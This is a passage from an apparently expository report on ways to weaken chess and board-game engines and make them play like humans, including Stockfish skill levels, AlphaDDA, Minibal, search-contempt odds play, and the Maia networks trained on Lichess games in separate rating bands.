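The eight levels are roughly 300 to 400 points apart in the range people mostly use. *Stockfish level and its rating*, a blog post by a Lichess user, puts level 1 at 800, level 4 at 1700 and level 8 at 3000 on the site's own scale. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than over-the-board ones, but a difference of 600 points at level 4 also shows how loosely the levels are matched to human strength. A player whose strength falls between two levels has to play an opponent that is somewhat too strong or too weak.

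### Stopping the training early

A program that learns by playing against itself starts with only the rules, and its developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as it improves. An early checkpoint can serve as a weak opponent because its policy and value estimate are still poor, even though it chooses the move it evaluates as best. Saving more checkpoints allows finer control over strength, but someone has to measure each one's strength in games because the amount of training does not translate directly into a rating.

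In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) used checkpoints in this way to create weak opponents. For each of seven board games, they trained 40 networks to evaluate positions and ran a tournament to separate the 20 strongest from the 20 weakest. To widen the gap, they replaced the weak networks with copies from day 20 of the 70-day training and checked that these were weaker. A program using the strong networks, with 20 seconds per move, won 95% of its games against the early copies, which had one second per move. The early copies were shown to be weak only relative to other programs, since nobody tested them against people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared early networks of Leela Chess Zero with human players to see whether a partly trained program resembles a weaker person.

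Using a smaller network has a similar effect. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained a much smaller network to imitate its full one. At 100,000 searches per move, it reached 2,873 Elo, 378 points below the full network. At 10,000 searches it reached 2,697, still far stronger than most people. Like an early checkpoint, a small network also needs a limit on its search to be a suitable opponent for a club player.

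### Playing for a level game

The handicaps described so far are fixed before the game begins. *AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2021) adjusts the handicap during play according to the program's value estimate. A high estimate suggests that the opponent has been making mistakes, so the program plays worse until the estimate falls, then plays better. The program needs no rating or record of earlier games. Fujita started with networks fully trained by the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, for Connect Four, standard Othello and 6×6 Othello. He tested three versions, each of which averages the value estimate over the last one to five turns.

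AlphaDDA1 changes the number of simulations, or rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, that it runs before each move:

N = 10^(−A × (v + B)), rounded up, with a fixed maximum

Here v is the average value from the program's own side, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A and B are constants, 2.0 and −1.4 for Connect Four, where the maximum is 200 simulations. The program uses all 200 when v is 0.25 or below, 64 when v is 0.5, 20 at 0.75 and 7 at 1. Fujita also found that the program's Connect Four rating hardly changed above 40 simulations. The program reaches 40 when v is about 0.6, so it starts to weaken noticeably only when it is already well ahead.

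AlphaDDA2 damages its network by switching off randomly chosen units near the output (dropout). The value from an undamaged copy determines the share of units switched off. In Connect Four, this share rises from zero at a value of 0.2 to its maximum of 95% just below 0.3, and in Othello it does so between 0.90 and 0.95. Because these ranges are narrow, this version in practice offers little between full strength and heavy damage.

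AlphaDDA3 changes the search's goal but not the network or the number of simulations. If the average value has been +0.6, it favours moves that lead to positions worth about −0.6, to cancel out its advantage. It also assumes that the opponent will keep producing positions of the same average value.

Each version played 100 games against each of eight programs. The table shows its percentage score against five of them, counting a draw as half a win. The two plain MCTS opponents have no neural network, and the minimax opponent uses a simple table of values.

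| Game | Version | AlphaZero | MCTS, 300 simulations | MCTS, 50 simulations | Minimax | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | AlphaDDA1 | 50 | 23 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 98 |
| | AlphaDDA2 | 41 | 31 | 79.5 | 73 | 100 |
| | AlphaDDA3 | 14 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 48.5 |
| 6×6 Othello | AlphaDDA1 | 30.5 | 34 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 97 |
| | AlphaDDA2 | 19.5 | 30 | 70.5 | 78 | 95 |
| | AlphaDDA3 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 41.5 | 48 |
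| Othello | AlphaDDA1 | 56 | 37.5 | 72 | 66 | 96.5 |
| | AlphaDDA2 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 76 | 76 | 99 |
| | AlphaDDA3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 23 | 52.5 |

Either side can win most of AlphaDDA1's matches. In Connect Four, full-strength AlphaZero is rated 623 points above the minimax program and should score about 97% against it, compared with 69.5% for AlphaDDA1. The adjustment fails against an opponent that plays random moves, because the trained network wins even with a single simulation or with 95% of the selected units switched off. AlphaDDA3 weakens itself too much. It gives away its advantage to balance the average value, then ends up in a bad position near the end of the game and cannot recover.

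A program's average score can look balanced even when its games are very uneven. AlphaDDA1 won 59% of its Othello games against a second minimax program, but it won 90% when it moved first and 28% when it moved second.

Fujita chose the constants by trying many combinations against five of the opponents and keeping those with the smallest difference between wins and losses. The method needs no information about the current opponent, but needs suitable practice opponents beforehand. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave object to this requirement and propose a search that balances the game without such tuning.

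Minibal builds on a form of minimax that repeatedly extends the most promising line instead of searching everything to a fixed depth. It keeps minimax's assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, but changes how the program chooses its own moves. One version, Minibal_n, picks the value closest to zero, of either sign. The other, Minibal_+, picks the smallest value that isn't negative or, if all values are negative, the one closest to zero. With four moves worth +0.7, +0.1, −0.05 and −0.6, minimax chooses the first, Minibal_+ the second and Minibal_n the third.

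The experiment covered chess, Chinese chess, international draughts, Lines of Action, Havannah and two relatives of five-in-a-row. In each game, the 20 strong networks met the 20 early checkpoints from both sides of the board, for a total of 800 games per search time. The measure of balance was the average gain, with 100% for winning every game and −100% for losing every game. At 20 seconds per move, the results over all seven games were:

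| Search | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 95% | 3% | 2% | 92.7% |
| Minibal_+ | 21% | 54% | 24% | −3.0% |
| Minibal_n | 1% | 30% | 69% | −69.0% |

Minibal_+ comes very close to an even result, but more than half of its games are draws, so its opponent wins less than half the time. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that Minibal_n loses so often because it keeps moving into slightly worse positions, any of which the opponent may turn into a win.

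Minibal_+ can also lose a game it could have won, because it chooses a move that looks only slightly favourable over a forced win it has found. An opponent who notices the missed win may feel that the program let them win. When the researchers made the program play every forced win it found, the average gain rose from −3.0% to 9.8%, still far from domination.

Very weak opponents are harder to balance against. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave used a plain MCTS program without an evaluation network as an opponent. Against it, Minibal_+ had an average gain of 38% at 20 seconds per move, compared with 100% for minimax, and only 2% at one second per move. Adjusting the search time could therefore restore the balance, but choosing the right time requires some knowledge of the opponent. Limiting the time of ordinary minimax did not make the games even, since it still won 99.6% of them with a hundredth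 of a second per move.

Neither Fujita nor Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested their programs against people. Even if their results carry over to human opponents, these methods cannot produce an opponent of a specified rating. Minibal_+ cannot be set to play at 1500, because it aims for an even game against any opponent. A pupil who improved would still get even games, and so could not tell from the results that they had improved.

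### Full strength from a worse start

Long before computers, chess players made games between unequal opponents fairer by giving odds. The stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece, or lets the weaker player make extra moves. In the nineteenth century, masters gave odds to persuade amateurs to play for money, and people described amateurs by the odds they needed, so a "rook player" was someone who needed a master to start without a rook. The engine developer and grandmaster Larry Kaufman still recommends odds for teaching, because the master does not have to blunder on purpose and the pupil can see progress as the handicap shrinks.

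The size of the odds sets the level, in uneven steps from a pawn, through a pawn and several extra moves, to a knight, a rook and a queen. The right step depends on the difference in strength between the two sides, so it helps to know the opponent's rating, but two players can also find it by trial, changing the odds after a run of one-sided results.

Go has a more regular system, in which the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game, usually one for each rank of difference and up to nine. A difference of one rank affects results more among stronger players. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) quotes estimates that the stronger player wins 75% of games with a rating advantage of 400 points between 20 kyu, near the beginner's end of the scale, and 6 kyu, but 100 points between 4 and 6 dan, among strong amateurs. One rank on the European scale is 100 points.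 A handicap that is wrong by one stone should therefore make little difference to beginners, but among strong amateurs it could turn an even match into one that one side wins 75% of the time.

Ordinary engines are poor at giving odds, such as starting without a queen. According to *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 in odds games before 2023. If the search assumes strong replies, every line looks bad without a queen, and the engine has little basis for choosing the lines in which a person is likely to go wrong. The developers of Leela Chess Zero responded by training networks specifically for odds games. At an event in Jerusalem in November 2025, a version that started without a rook had a performance rating of 2321 against strong human players.

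More search did not always help these programs. Without a queen, Leela won more often against a fixed opponent when it went from 100 to 800 nodes per move, then less often at 20,000. With that much search, it began to play as it would in a normal game, as if the opponent would find the best defence. Search-contempt, Joshi's modification of Monte Carlo tree search, keeps the opponent's expected mistakes in the search. It changes only how the search handles the opponent's turns. After a fixed number of ordinary visits, it freezes each reply's share of the visits and keeps sampling replies in those proportions.

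Suppose the limit is 10 visits, and at that point a natural-looking reply has 6, a second reply 3 and a third 1. If a deeper search shows that the natural reply loses a rook and only the third one holds, a normal search moves nearly all further visits to the third. Search-contempt continues to expect the natural reply 60% of the time, so the program's trap keeps its high value and the program is more likely to set it. A lower limit represents a weaker opponent. The winning percentages without a queen were:

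| Nodes per move | Normal search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Search-contempt assumes the opponent plays like Leela's own network after a very short search, but people may make mistakes in different positions. Even so, Joshi reports that Leela's odds-playing programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online after adopting the method.

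## Why weakened engines do not play like people

A rating sums up a player's results in one number, and very different policies can produce the same results. Suppose one player loses 50 centipawns on every move of a 40-move game, while another plays 38 perfect moves and loses 1,000 centipawns on each of the other two. Both lose an average of 50 centipawns per move, but their play looks very different. On the Lichess curve, losing 50 centipawns from a level position lowers the chance of winning by 4.6 percentage points, which is too little to count as a blunder, so the first player may finish the game without one. Losing 1,000 lowers it by 47.5 points, so the second player makes two enormous blunders.

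Equal average losses don't guarantee equal ratings either. Suppose each player has White against an opponent who also loses 50 centipawns per move, and assume for simplicity that the evaluation is just the sum of these losses. The steady player's game stays close to level. The erratic player gains 50 centipawns per move until the first big mistake. If it comes on move 5, the evaluation drops from +200 to −800, and White has a 5% chance of winning. If it comes on move 35, the evaluation drops from +1700 to +700, and White has a 93% chance, though Black might well have resigned before the mistake. The erratic player's results depend heavily on when the mistakes happen, which the average doesn't show.

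By the same arithmetic, an engine that is strong on its other moves needs frequent or gross errors to reach a low rating. An opponent who loses 50 centipawns per move gives away 2,000 in 40 moves, and the engine has to give away about as much to keep the game even. It could make two errors of 1,000 centipawns, four of 500 or twenty of 100. A single error of 300, the value of a knight or bishop, would leave it 1,700 ahead.

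Klein (2022), a self-described weak player, gives an anecdotal account in *Neural Networks for Chess* of practising against engines reduced to his own level. After a few moves, the engine would give up a bishop for a pawn, get nothing else in return, and then play like a grandmaster for the rest of the game. An engine that calculates like a grandmaster can still beat an amateur after losing a bishop, so a handicap of this kind may not even make the game fair.

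### What human mistakes depend on

People's mistakes depend on what they notice and how far they calculate. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* cites classic psychological studies in which expertise changed how players perceived a position and how deeply they searched it. It also cites a 2017 study by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who found that the chance of an error depends on both the player's skill and the difficulty of the position.

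A programmer who wants to imitate these mistakes needs a more specific account of what makes a threat hard to see. Rollason, in *Playing Badly Well*, published one in 2019 for Treebeard, a commercial chess program. In Rollason's model, a player is more likely to overlook an attack on a piece when:

- the attacker is far away, or attacks from somewhere other than the same row or column
- only one piece is attacking
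- the attacker has not moved recently
- the piece has a defender, but a pin or another duty has made that defender useless
- the piece is worth less than a queen
- the attack arises only several moves ahead, which Rollason considers probably the most important factor

Rollason illustrates the model with an opening trap. White has just moved a pawn to g3, and only Black's bishop stands between the two queens on the d-file. Black sacrifices a knight on f2, and the white king takes it, leaving the white queen unprotected. The bishop then captures on g3 with check, which opens the file. White has to deal with the check, so Black can take the queen. Most players would immediately notice a direct attack on their queen, but this attack appears only when the bishop moves, three half-moves into the line.

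At a very low level, Treebeard found the trick immediately with its human-style errors off but missed it with them on, although it searched to the same depth and examined the same number of positions. Random noise in the evaluation could cause the same oversight only if the errors reached about three quarters of a pawn. Rollason argues that noise this large would outweigh the much smaller differences between moves in quiet positions, so the program would make one believable mistake and play horribly otherwise.

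With these errors and the same search depth, Treebeard won between 15% and 40% of its games, depending on the setting. Rollason admits to having no formal proof that the mistakes seem human, and points instead to the program's popularity and favourable reviews. At its lowest levels, Treebeard still relies heavily on random play, because complete beginners want an opponent they can beat.

Habit also affects how people play. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) refers to documented "invisible moves", which people tend to miss, and to a bias towards advancing pieces over retreating them. Maia, a network trained on human games, showed most of the biases it was checked for, but it was no more reluctant to move backwards than Leela, which learned from games against itself. Time pressure also affects people's mistakes. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* cites research in which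 players short of time lost more accuracy on complex decisions than on simple ones.

A random handicap doesn't account for how hard a mistake is for a person to see or how much time the player has left. For example, two moves might both lose 300 centipawns, one because it leaves a knight where a pawn can take it and the other because it allows a combination five half-moves long. Most club players would avoid the first move, but many would play the second. Stockfish's Skill Level computes its random bonus from the candidates' scores alone, so once the search has found both refutations, the engine is about as likely to play one move as the other. It is also as likely to blunder with ten minutes left as with ten seconds, provided its search reaches the required depth.

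Klein gives an example in which the size of an error is misleading. A black pawn attacks White's bishop, and the engine Fruit 2.1 scores the retreat to b3 at 0.0. The next best move scores about −1.5 and lets Black take the bishop. A program with a two-pawn handicap may allow this second move, but Klein says that any human player, however weak, would move the bishop. A programmer can forbid moves that score far below the best one, but a loss of 1.5 pawns is within the handicap.

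A depth limit makes an engine miss long combinations, as people do. But the engine finds every attack within the limit, anywhere on the board, and misses almost everything beyond it. People become gradually more likely to overlook something with each move they have to imagine.

### How often weakened engines choose human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how closely weakened engines follow human choices. They limited Stockfish to each search depth from 1 to 15 and compared its moves with those of Lichess players in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. They drew 10,000 games, or roughly 500,000 positions, from each band. They also tested eight versions of Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its training. Leela's own ratings rank these versions by strength but are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

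The table shows the rating band in which each of several of the engines was most accurate. An engine that played like a weak person should be most accurate in a low band.

| Engine | Highest move-matching accuracy | Rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
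| Leela, rated 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Across all rating bands, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Its accuracy rose with the players' ratings at every depth, so even at depth 1 it resembled strong players more than weak ones. At depth 15 it matched players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. The strongest version of Stockfish available is the best at predicting even a fairly weak player's moves, although it plays far better than that player.

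A weak engine can produce a rising curve, matching stronger players' moves more often than weaker players'. Suppose that players rated 1100 find the best move in 40% of positions and players rated 1900 in 50%. An engine plays the best move 80% of the time and otherwise picks a move that no person would play. If its errors fall at random, it matches the weaker group in 32% of positions and the stronger group in 40%. If the engine plays the best move only half the time, the figures fall to 20% and 25%. More errors therefore lower the whole curve without moving its peak towards weaker players.

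Real limits on search depth lower the curve much less than this. Stockfish at depth 1 and at depth 15 chose the same move in only 45% of positions, but their highest accuracies at matching human moves differ by just two percentage points. The shallow version must therefore often match the human move in positions where the deep version does not. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost identical accuracy despite large differences in strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish gains and loses strength largely independently of how people do.

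Part of the rise may occur because stronger players are easier to predict. Every engine and model in the study tended to be more accurate when the human had played a good move, and good moves are more common at higher ratings. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained on games from one rating band predict moves best near that band, even when its players are weak.

Leela's accuracy curves were nearly flat. The version rated 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it was no more typical of one level than of another. The weakest versions matched the weakest players best, as one would want, but their accuracy was very low. A network early in its training is close to its random starting point and makes many mistakes that few people make. The strongest version reached 46% with a nearly flat curve, so it would predict the moves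 of players rated 1100 far better than the early version that peaked at that rating.

These figures are from 2020. Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation function at the time and has since adopted a neural network, so its exact percentages may have changed.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested depth limits and training checkpoints but no deliberate random errors. Microsoft Research's summary of their work, *The human side of AI for chess*, says that depth-limited Stockfish looks like the normal engine with a lot of noise added, but this describes only the shape of the curves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that Skill Level produces a different kind of play from a depth limit, because the engine can calculate deeply and still choose a poor candidate. This is truer of the higher levels than of level 0, where Stockfish chooses after searching a single half-move.

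There is some direct evidence on random choice, since the visit-count rule for Monte Carlo tree search came last in a comparison of move-matching accuracy. For Skill Level itself, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, asked 24 players to tell whether they were facing a person or a computer. Each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents:

- a person whose rating was equivalent to about 1136 on Lichess
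- the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100
- Stockfish 16 at Skill Level 4
- Stockfish 16 at full strength

The experimenter entered each opponent's move after about ten seconds, so that participants could not recognise an engine by its speed. The games started from quiet, roughly level positions at move 10. Before the experiment, participants said they would look for odd mistakes, such as needless sacrifices, and for very precise tactics.

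The players called the weakened Stockfish's moves "strange" relatively often, whereas they often mistook Maia for a person. They usually recognised full-strength Stockfish as an engine, in 75% of cases according to *CASE STUDY*, a summary by SR Research, the company that made the experiment's eye tracker. Eisma and colleagues conclude that passing such a test depends on whether a program's inferior moves match the ones people make.

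The opponents in this comparison were not equally strong, which weakens it. Stockfish's conversion formula puts Skill Level 4 at about 1950 on the engine's own scale. Even allowing for differences between scales, this version was probably much stronger than the human opponent and Maia. Strength alone is unlikely to explain the strange moves, since Eisma and colleagues single out the weakened version for them, even though the full-strength engine was far stronger. Still, a fairer test would first match the opponents by their results against people. Eisma and colleagues also did not measure how often Skill Level matches human moves in each rating band, which would be the direct counterpart of the depth experiment.

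### Predicting where people blunder

Random errors would imitate weak players reasonably well if weak players were strong players with more random lapses. Microsoft Research considered this possibility and noted that, if it were true, nobody could predict which mistakes a player rated 1100 would make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested part of the idea by training models to predict whether a person's next move would be a blunder.

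The training set came from Lichess games played between April 2017 and September 2019 that already had Stockfish evaluations, as about a tenth of Lichess games do. It excluded very fast games and moves made in time trouble. Because most moves are not blunders, many non-blunders were discarded at random, which left 182 million blunders and 272 million non-blunders. The test set, from October 2019, had 9 million of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

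Each type of model was trained twice, once with only the position as input and once with additional information that a live observer could have, including the players' ratings, the share of time each had left and the engine's evaluation.

| Model | Position only | Position and game information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
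| Convolutional network based on AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The best network was right in 71.7% of cases. Adding the clock, the ratings and the evaluation improved every model, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The network would give many false alarms in real games, where blunders are less common than in the test set. Suppose that one move in ten is a blunder and the network is right 71.7% of the time both for blunders and for other moves. Then about 22% of the positions it flags would lead to a blunder, compared with 10% of all positions.

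In a further experiment, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg predicted blunders by groups of players instead of individuals. They collected positions that had occurred more than ten times and trained networks to predict whether over 10% of the players who faced each position had blundered. They used about 1.06 million positions for training and 119,000 for testing, again with equal numbers of both kinds. The best network reached 76.9% accuracy. They suggest that this was easier than predicting individual blunders because grouping many decisions averages out some of the noise. Nearly all the positions came from the opening or late in the game.

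The models predicted blunders from the position alone better than chance, so people's blunders are not equally likely in every position. This is weaker evidence against using a random handicap to imitate people, because an engine with such a handicap also blunders more in some positions than in others. At Skill Level 0, Stockfish is much more likely to blunder when only one of its four candidate moves is good, and a network could learn to recognise those positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not train their models on a weakened engine's games for comparison.

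People's mistakes are partly predictable. According to Microsoft Research, when a person leaves a queen to be taken for free, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% for a random guess. This suggests that many people are drawn to the same wrong move in similar positions. Microsoft Research proposes using such predictions in teaching, since predictable mistakes are easier to work on than random ones.

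Many human blunders are still hard to predict, even for newer models. *Otter* (2026), a model of human play that also uses the clock and the game's history, predicts too few of them. Each blunder is rare, so it has little influence on training, and the model usually predicts a sensible move instead. For players rated below 1100, the move played was among Otter's five most likely moves 86% of the time. Predicting which moves might tempt a weak player is evidently much easier than predicting which one the player will choose.

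### Differences in style at equal strength

Move matching compares individual decisions, but players of equal strength can also differ in the kind of game they steer towards. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* measures how long players leave pieces in contact without resolving the situation by captures. For every position, the researchers build a network that links pieces attacking or defending one another, along with the empty squares they contest. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix representing this network, and it grows as the links become denser. The tension load is the sum of the tension values over the first 150 half-moves.

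In rapid games on Lichess, the tension load increases roughly linearly with the players' ratings. At depths 1 to 5, Stockfish had a consistently higher tension load than people with the same estimated rating. It kept more threats and defences on the board, while people tended to reach simpler positions. A depth limit can therefore reduce an engine to human strength without making it play like a person.

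The size of this difference is uncertain because the engine's ratings are rough estimates from older experiments with different engines and conditions. Tension rises with strength, so if the engine at depth 3 is stronger than its estimated rating, the study compared it with weaker players, and some of the extra tension only reflects better play. The openings may also have contributed, because the study's standard procedure started Stockfish's games with the first 12 half-moves of games between top players, while the Lichess players chose their own openings.

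Another set of simulations in the study suggests how random errors affect the character of a game. In these, Stockfish either played its depth-1 move or picked any legal move at random. Tension was highest when all moves were random and lowest when roughly 40% to 70% of the moves came from the engine. The random moves left pieces where the opponent could take them, and the depth-1 moves took them, so the board emptied quickly. Among people, by contrast, tension falls steadily as ratings fall. But depth 1 is already very weak, and a strong engine that makes only occasional random errors might follow a different pattern.

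## Maia: one network for each band of ratings

A developer can train a network on games between people and have it play the move that people are most likely to choose, instead of weakening a strong engine. This had already been done for strong players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites a Go network from 2017 that predicted 54.7% of professionals' moves. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that each model ordinary chess players at a different level. Monroe and colleagues credit Maia as the first system to model human chess across skill levels.

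### Choosing the games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted games from Lichess into rating bands 100 points wide, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and named each network after the lower end of its band. They kept a game only if both players were in the same band, so Maia 1500 learned only from games between players rated 1500 to 1599.

Maia's training data excludes games in which each player had a minute or less, because at that speed people often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. In the remaining games, it also excludes every move made after either player had fallen below 30 seconds. Maia does not receive the clock as an input, so it could not have learned to treat hurried moves differently from considered ones.

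To cover the whole period from 2017 to 2019, the researchers split each year's games into blocks of 200,000 and drew 20 blocks per year for each rating band. This gave each network 12 million training games, which is enough for Leela Chess Zero to go from random moves to superhuman play. The test games all came from December 2019, which the researchers kept out of the training data.

The training program kept each position with a probability of 1/32, so a game of 80 half-moves supplied an average of 2.5 positions on each pass through the data. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and lead to the same result, so using all of them would have added little variety. Each network processed about 410 million positions over 400,000 training steps of 1,024 positions each.

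### What the network learns to predict

Maia uses the same type of network as AlphaZero and Leela, which outputs a policy and a value estimate. It is small, with six blocks of two layers each. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried a network with 24 much wider blocks, but it was only slightly more accurate and needed considerably more computation.

For each position, training reduces the sum of two errors, which count equally:

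loss = −ln p(m) + (v − z)²

Here m is the move the person played, p(m) is the probability the policy gave that move, v is the predicted result and z is the actual result of the game. AlphaZero's training has a similar form, but its policy learns to imitate the outcome of its own search.

The first term makes the policy match how often people choose each move. Suppose 60% of the players in a band recapture with a pawn and 40% with a knight. If the policy gives the pawn capture 60%, the first term averages 0.67. If it gives the pawn capture 90%, the average rises to 0.98, because the penalty is large whenever someone takes with the knight. This term doesn't depend on which capture is better, so if most players in the band make the same mistake, the network has a lower loss when it predicts that mistake.

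### Why Maia does not search

Maia evaluates the current position once and plays the legal move with the highest probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether a short search would help. With 10 rollouts of Monte Carlo tree search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more rollouts made no further difference.

Maia is meant to predict human moves, and adding a search can make its predictions worse by favoring stronger moves. Suppose a natural-looking capture allows a fork two half-moves later, and most players in the band miss the fork. The policy has learned to give the capture a high probability. A search that reaches the fork lowers the capture's value and shifts visits to a safer move that fewer people would play.

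This effect depends on how far the search can depart from the policy. Jacob and colleagues added 50 rollouts to the Maia networks and varied one constant, c. At each step, their search tries the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its policy probability, n is the number of visits it has had and N is the number for all moves together. A large c keeps the search close to the human policy, and a small c lets the value estimates decide. The table shows how often each network matched players from its own band.

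| Search | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

A search that stays close to the human policy slightly improves the predictions, and the gain is larger for stronger players. Jacob and colleagues think this is because stronger players plan further ahead. The losses in the table are all smaller than the 5 to 10 points measured in 2020, so the earlier search probably gave the human policy even less weight. Leaving search out was reasonable for Maia, particularly at the lower levels, but the 2020 experiment doesn't show that search always makes predictions less accurate.

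McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also gave Maia the 12 half-moves that led to the position, which raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Later papers differ on whether Maia had this input. Monroe and colleagues list it among the models without history, while *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) says, like the original paper, that it used recent positions.

### How well each network matches its own band

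McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested every network on the same nine sets of positions as Stockfish and Leela. They list the best result for five of the networks:

| Network | Band with the highest accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Accuracy falls smoothly on both sides of each peak. Maia's lowest accuracy, 46%, came when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and it equals the best accuracy of any Stockfish or Leela version on any band. With about 500,000 positions per band, the sampling error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.07 percentage points, or somewhat more because positions from the same game are related, so differences of a whole point are not due to chance.

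Four of the five curves peak one or two bands above the training band. One likely reason is that stronger players are easier to predict, so every curve tilts upwards towards the higher ratings. Another is that a network's first choice is the most popular move in its band. Individual players often make their own errors instead, so the first choice resembles the play of someone slightly stronger than average for the band.

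Tang and colleagues, who include the original Maia researchers, later tested three of the networks again on players in three broader groups:

| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Over 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% |

The order of the networks reverses between the weakest and the strongest group, but choosing the right band matters less than using human games at all. For players rated up to 1600, the best of three Leela versions matched 40.5% of moves in the same test. Maia 1900, trained on much stronger players, did 8 percentage points better, and Maia 1100 was 3 points better still. The gain from using human games may be somewhat smaller than 8 points, since Leela's strongest version did better in the 2020 tests.

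### Predicting good moves and mistakes

Maia's advantage does not seem to come mainly from easy cases such as obvious recaptures. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had Stockfish evaluate the positions at depth 15, converted its evaluations into winning chances, and grouped the positions by the difference between the best move and the second-best. When this difference is large, only one move is good, and it is often easy to see. All the models did better in such positions, but Maia's lead over Leela was about the same as in positions with several good moves.

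Maia and Leela both predicted human moves less accurately when those moves did more damage to the player's winning chances, since a position usually offers many bad moves. Still, nearly every Maia network was more accurate than every Leela version at almost every level of move quality, including blunders.

Maia predicts the exact move in more than 25% of gross blunders. This is difficult because the network must assign the blunder a higher probability than any other single move. Suppose that 30% of players in some position overlook the threat to their queen and make the same natural move, while 50% move the queen to safety. Even if Maia's policy has these percentages exactly right, its first choice is the queen move, so it predicts none of the blunders.

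The 25% figure covers only positions in which the person blundered. It leaves out cases in which Maia predicted a blunder and the person played well, so it is a poor measure of how useful the network would be for warning of blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried using the move-prediction networks to forecast blunders, but networks trained specifically for that task were far better.

### Are weak players strong players who blunder at random?

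CSSLab, the University of Toronto research group behind Maia, presents the results as evidence against the simple theory that weak players are strong players with more random blunders. If the theory were true, all nine networks would have the same accuracy curve, which would rise with the players' ratings. Suppose each position has one good move, which players rated 1900 find 70% of the time and players rated 1100 find 50% of the time, and the rest of their moves are spread evenly over about 29 alternatives. A player rated 1100 would then choose any particular bad move less than 2% of the time, so the good move would be the most likely at both levels. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 would therefore both learn to predict the good move in every position, and both would be right 50% of the time for players rated 1100 and 70% of the time for players rated 1900.

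Stockfish's Skill Level has this property if the search depth is held constant. The best of four candidates with different scores is the most likely choice at both level 0 and level 19, so networks trained on games at the two levels would have the same first choice. In practice the levels also differ in search depth, so the networks would not be identical.

In the human data tested by Tang and colleagues, by contrast, Maia 1100 was 3 points more accurate than Maia 1900 for players rated up to 1600 and 7 points less accurate for those over 2000. Random blunders cannot produce this reversal. In some positions, the most common move must differ between weaker and stronger players, and the networks must have learned to recognise some of these positions. CSSLab concludes that an "1100-rated style" exists, which surprised the researchers.

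The reversal rules out the strict form of the theory, but it does not alone prove that weak players' mistakes are predictable. Players of different strengths could also prefer different sound moves. If players rated 1100 tended to exchange pieces where players rated 1900 did not, and both choices were equally good, the curves would peak in different bands even if blunders were random. Maia predicts blunders better than Leela does, which is direct evidence about mistakes. A tighter test would compare how well Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predict the blunders of players rated 1100.

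The peaks also do not show how much of human error is predictable. Each network fails to predict nearly half the moves in its own band. Some of the moves it misses are reasonable alternatives, and some are mistakes that no model could foresee. All these results are compatible with a weaker version of the theory, in which some blunders follow a pattern and many are random.

The networks' agreement with one another also shows how much the levels have in common. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often two networks chose the same move over all the test positions:

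| Difference between the training bands | Agreement |
|---|---|
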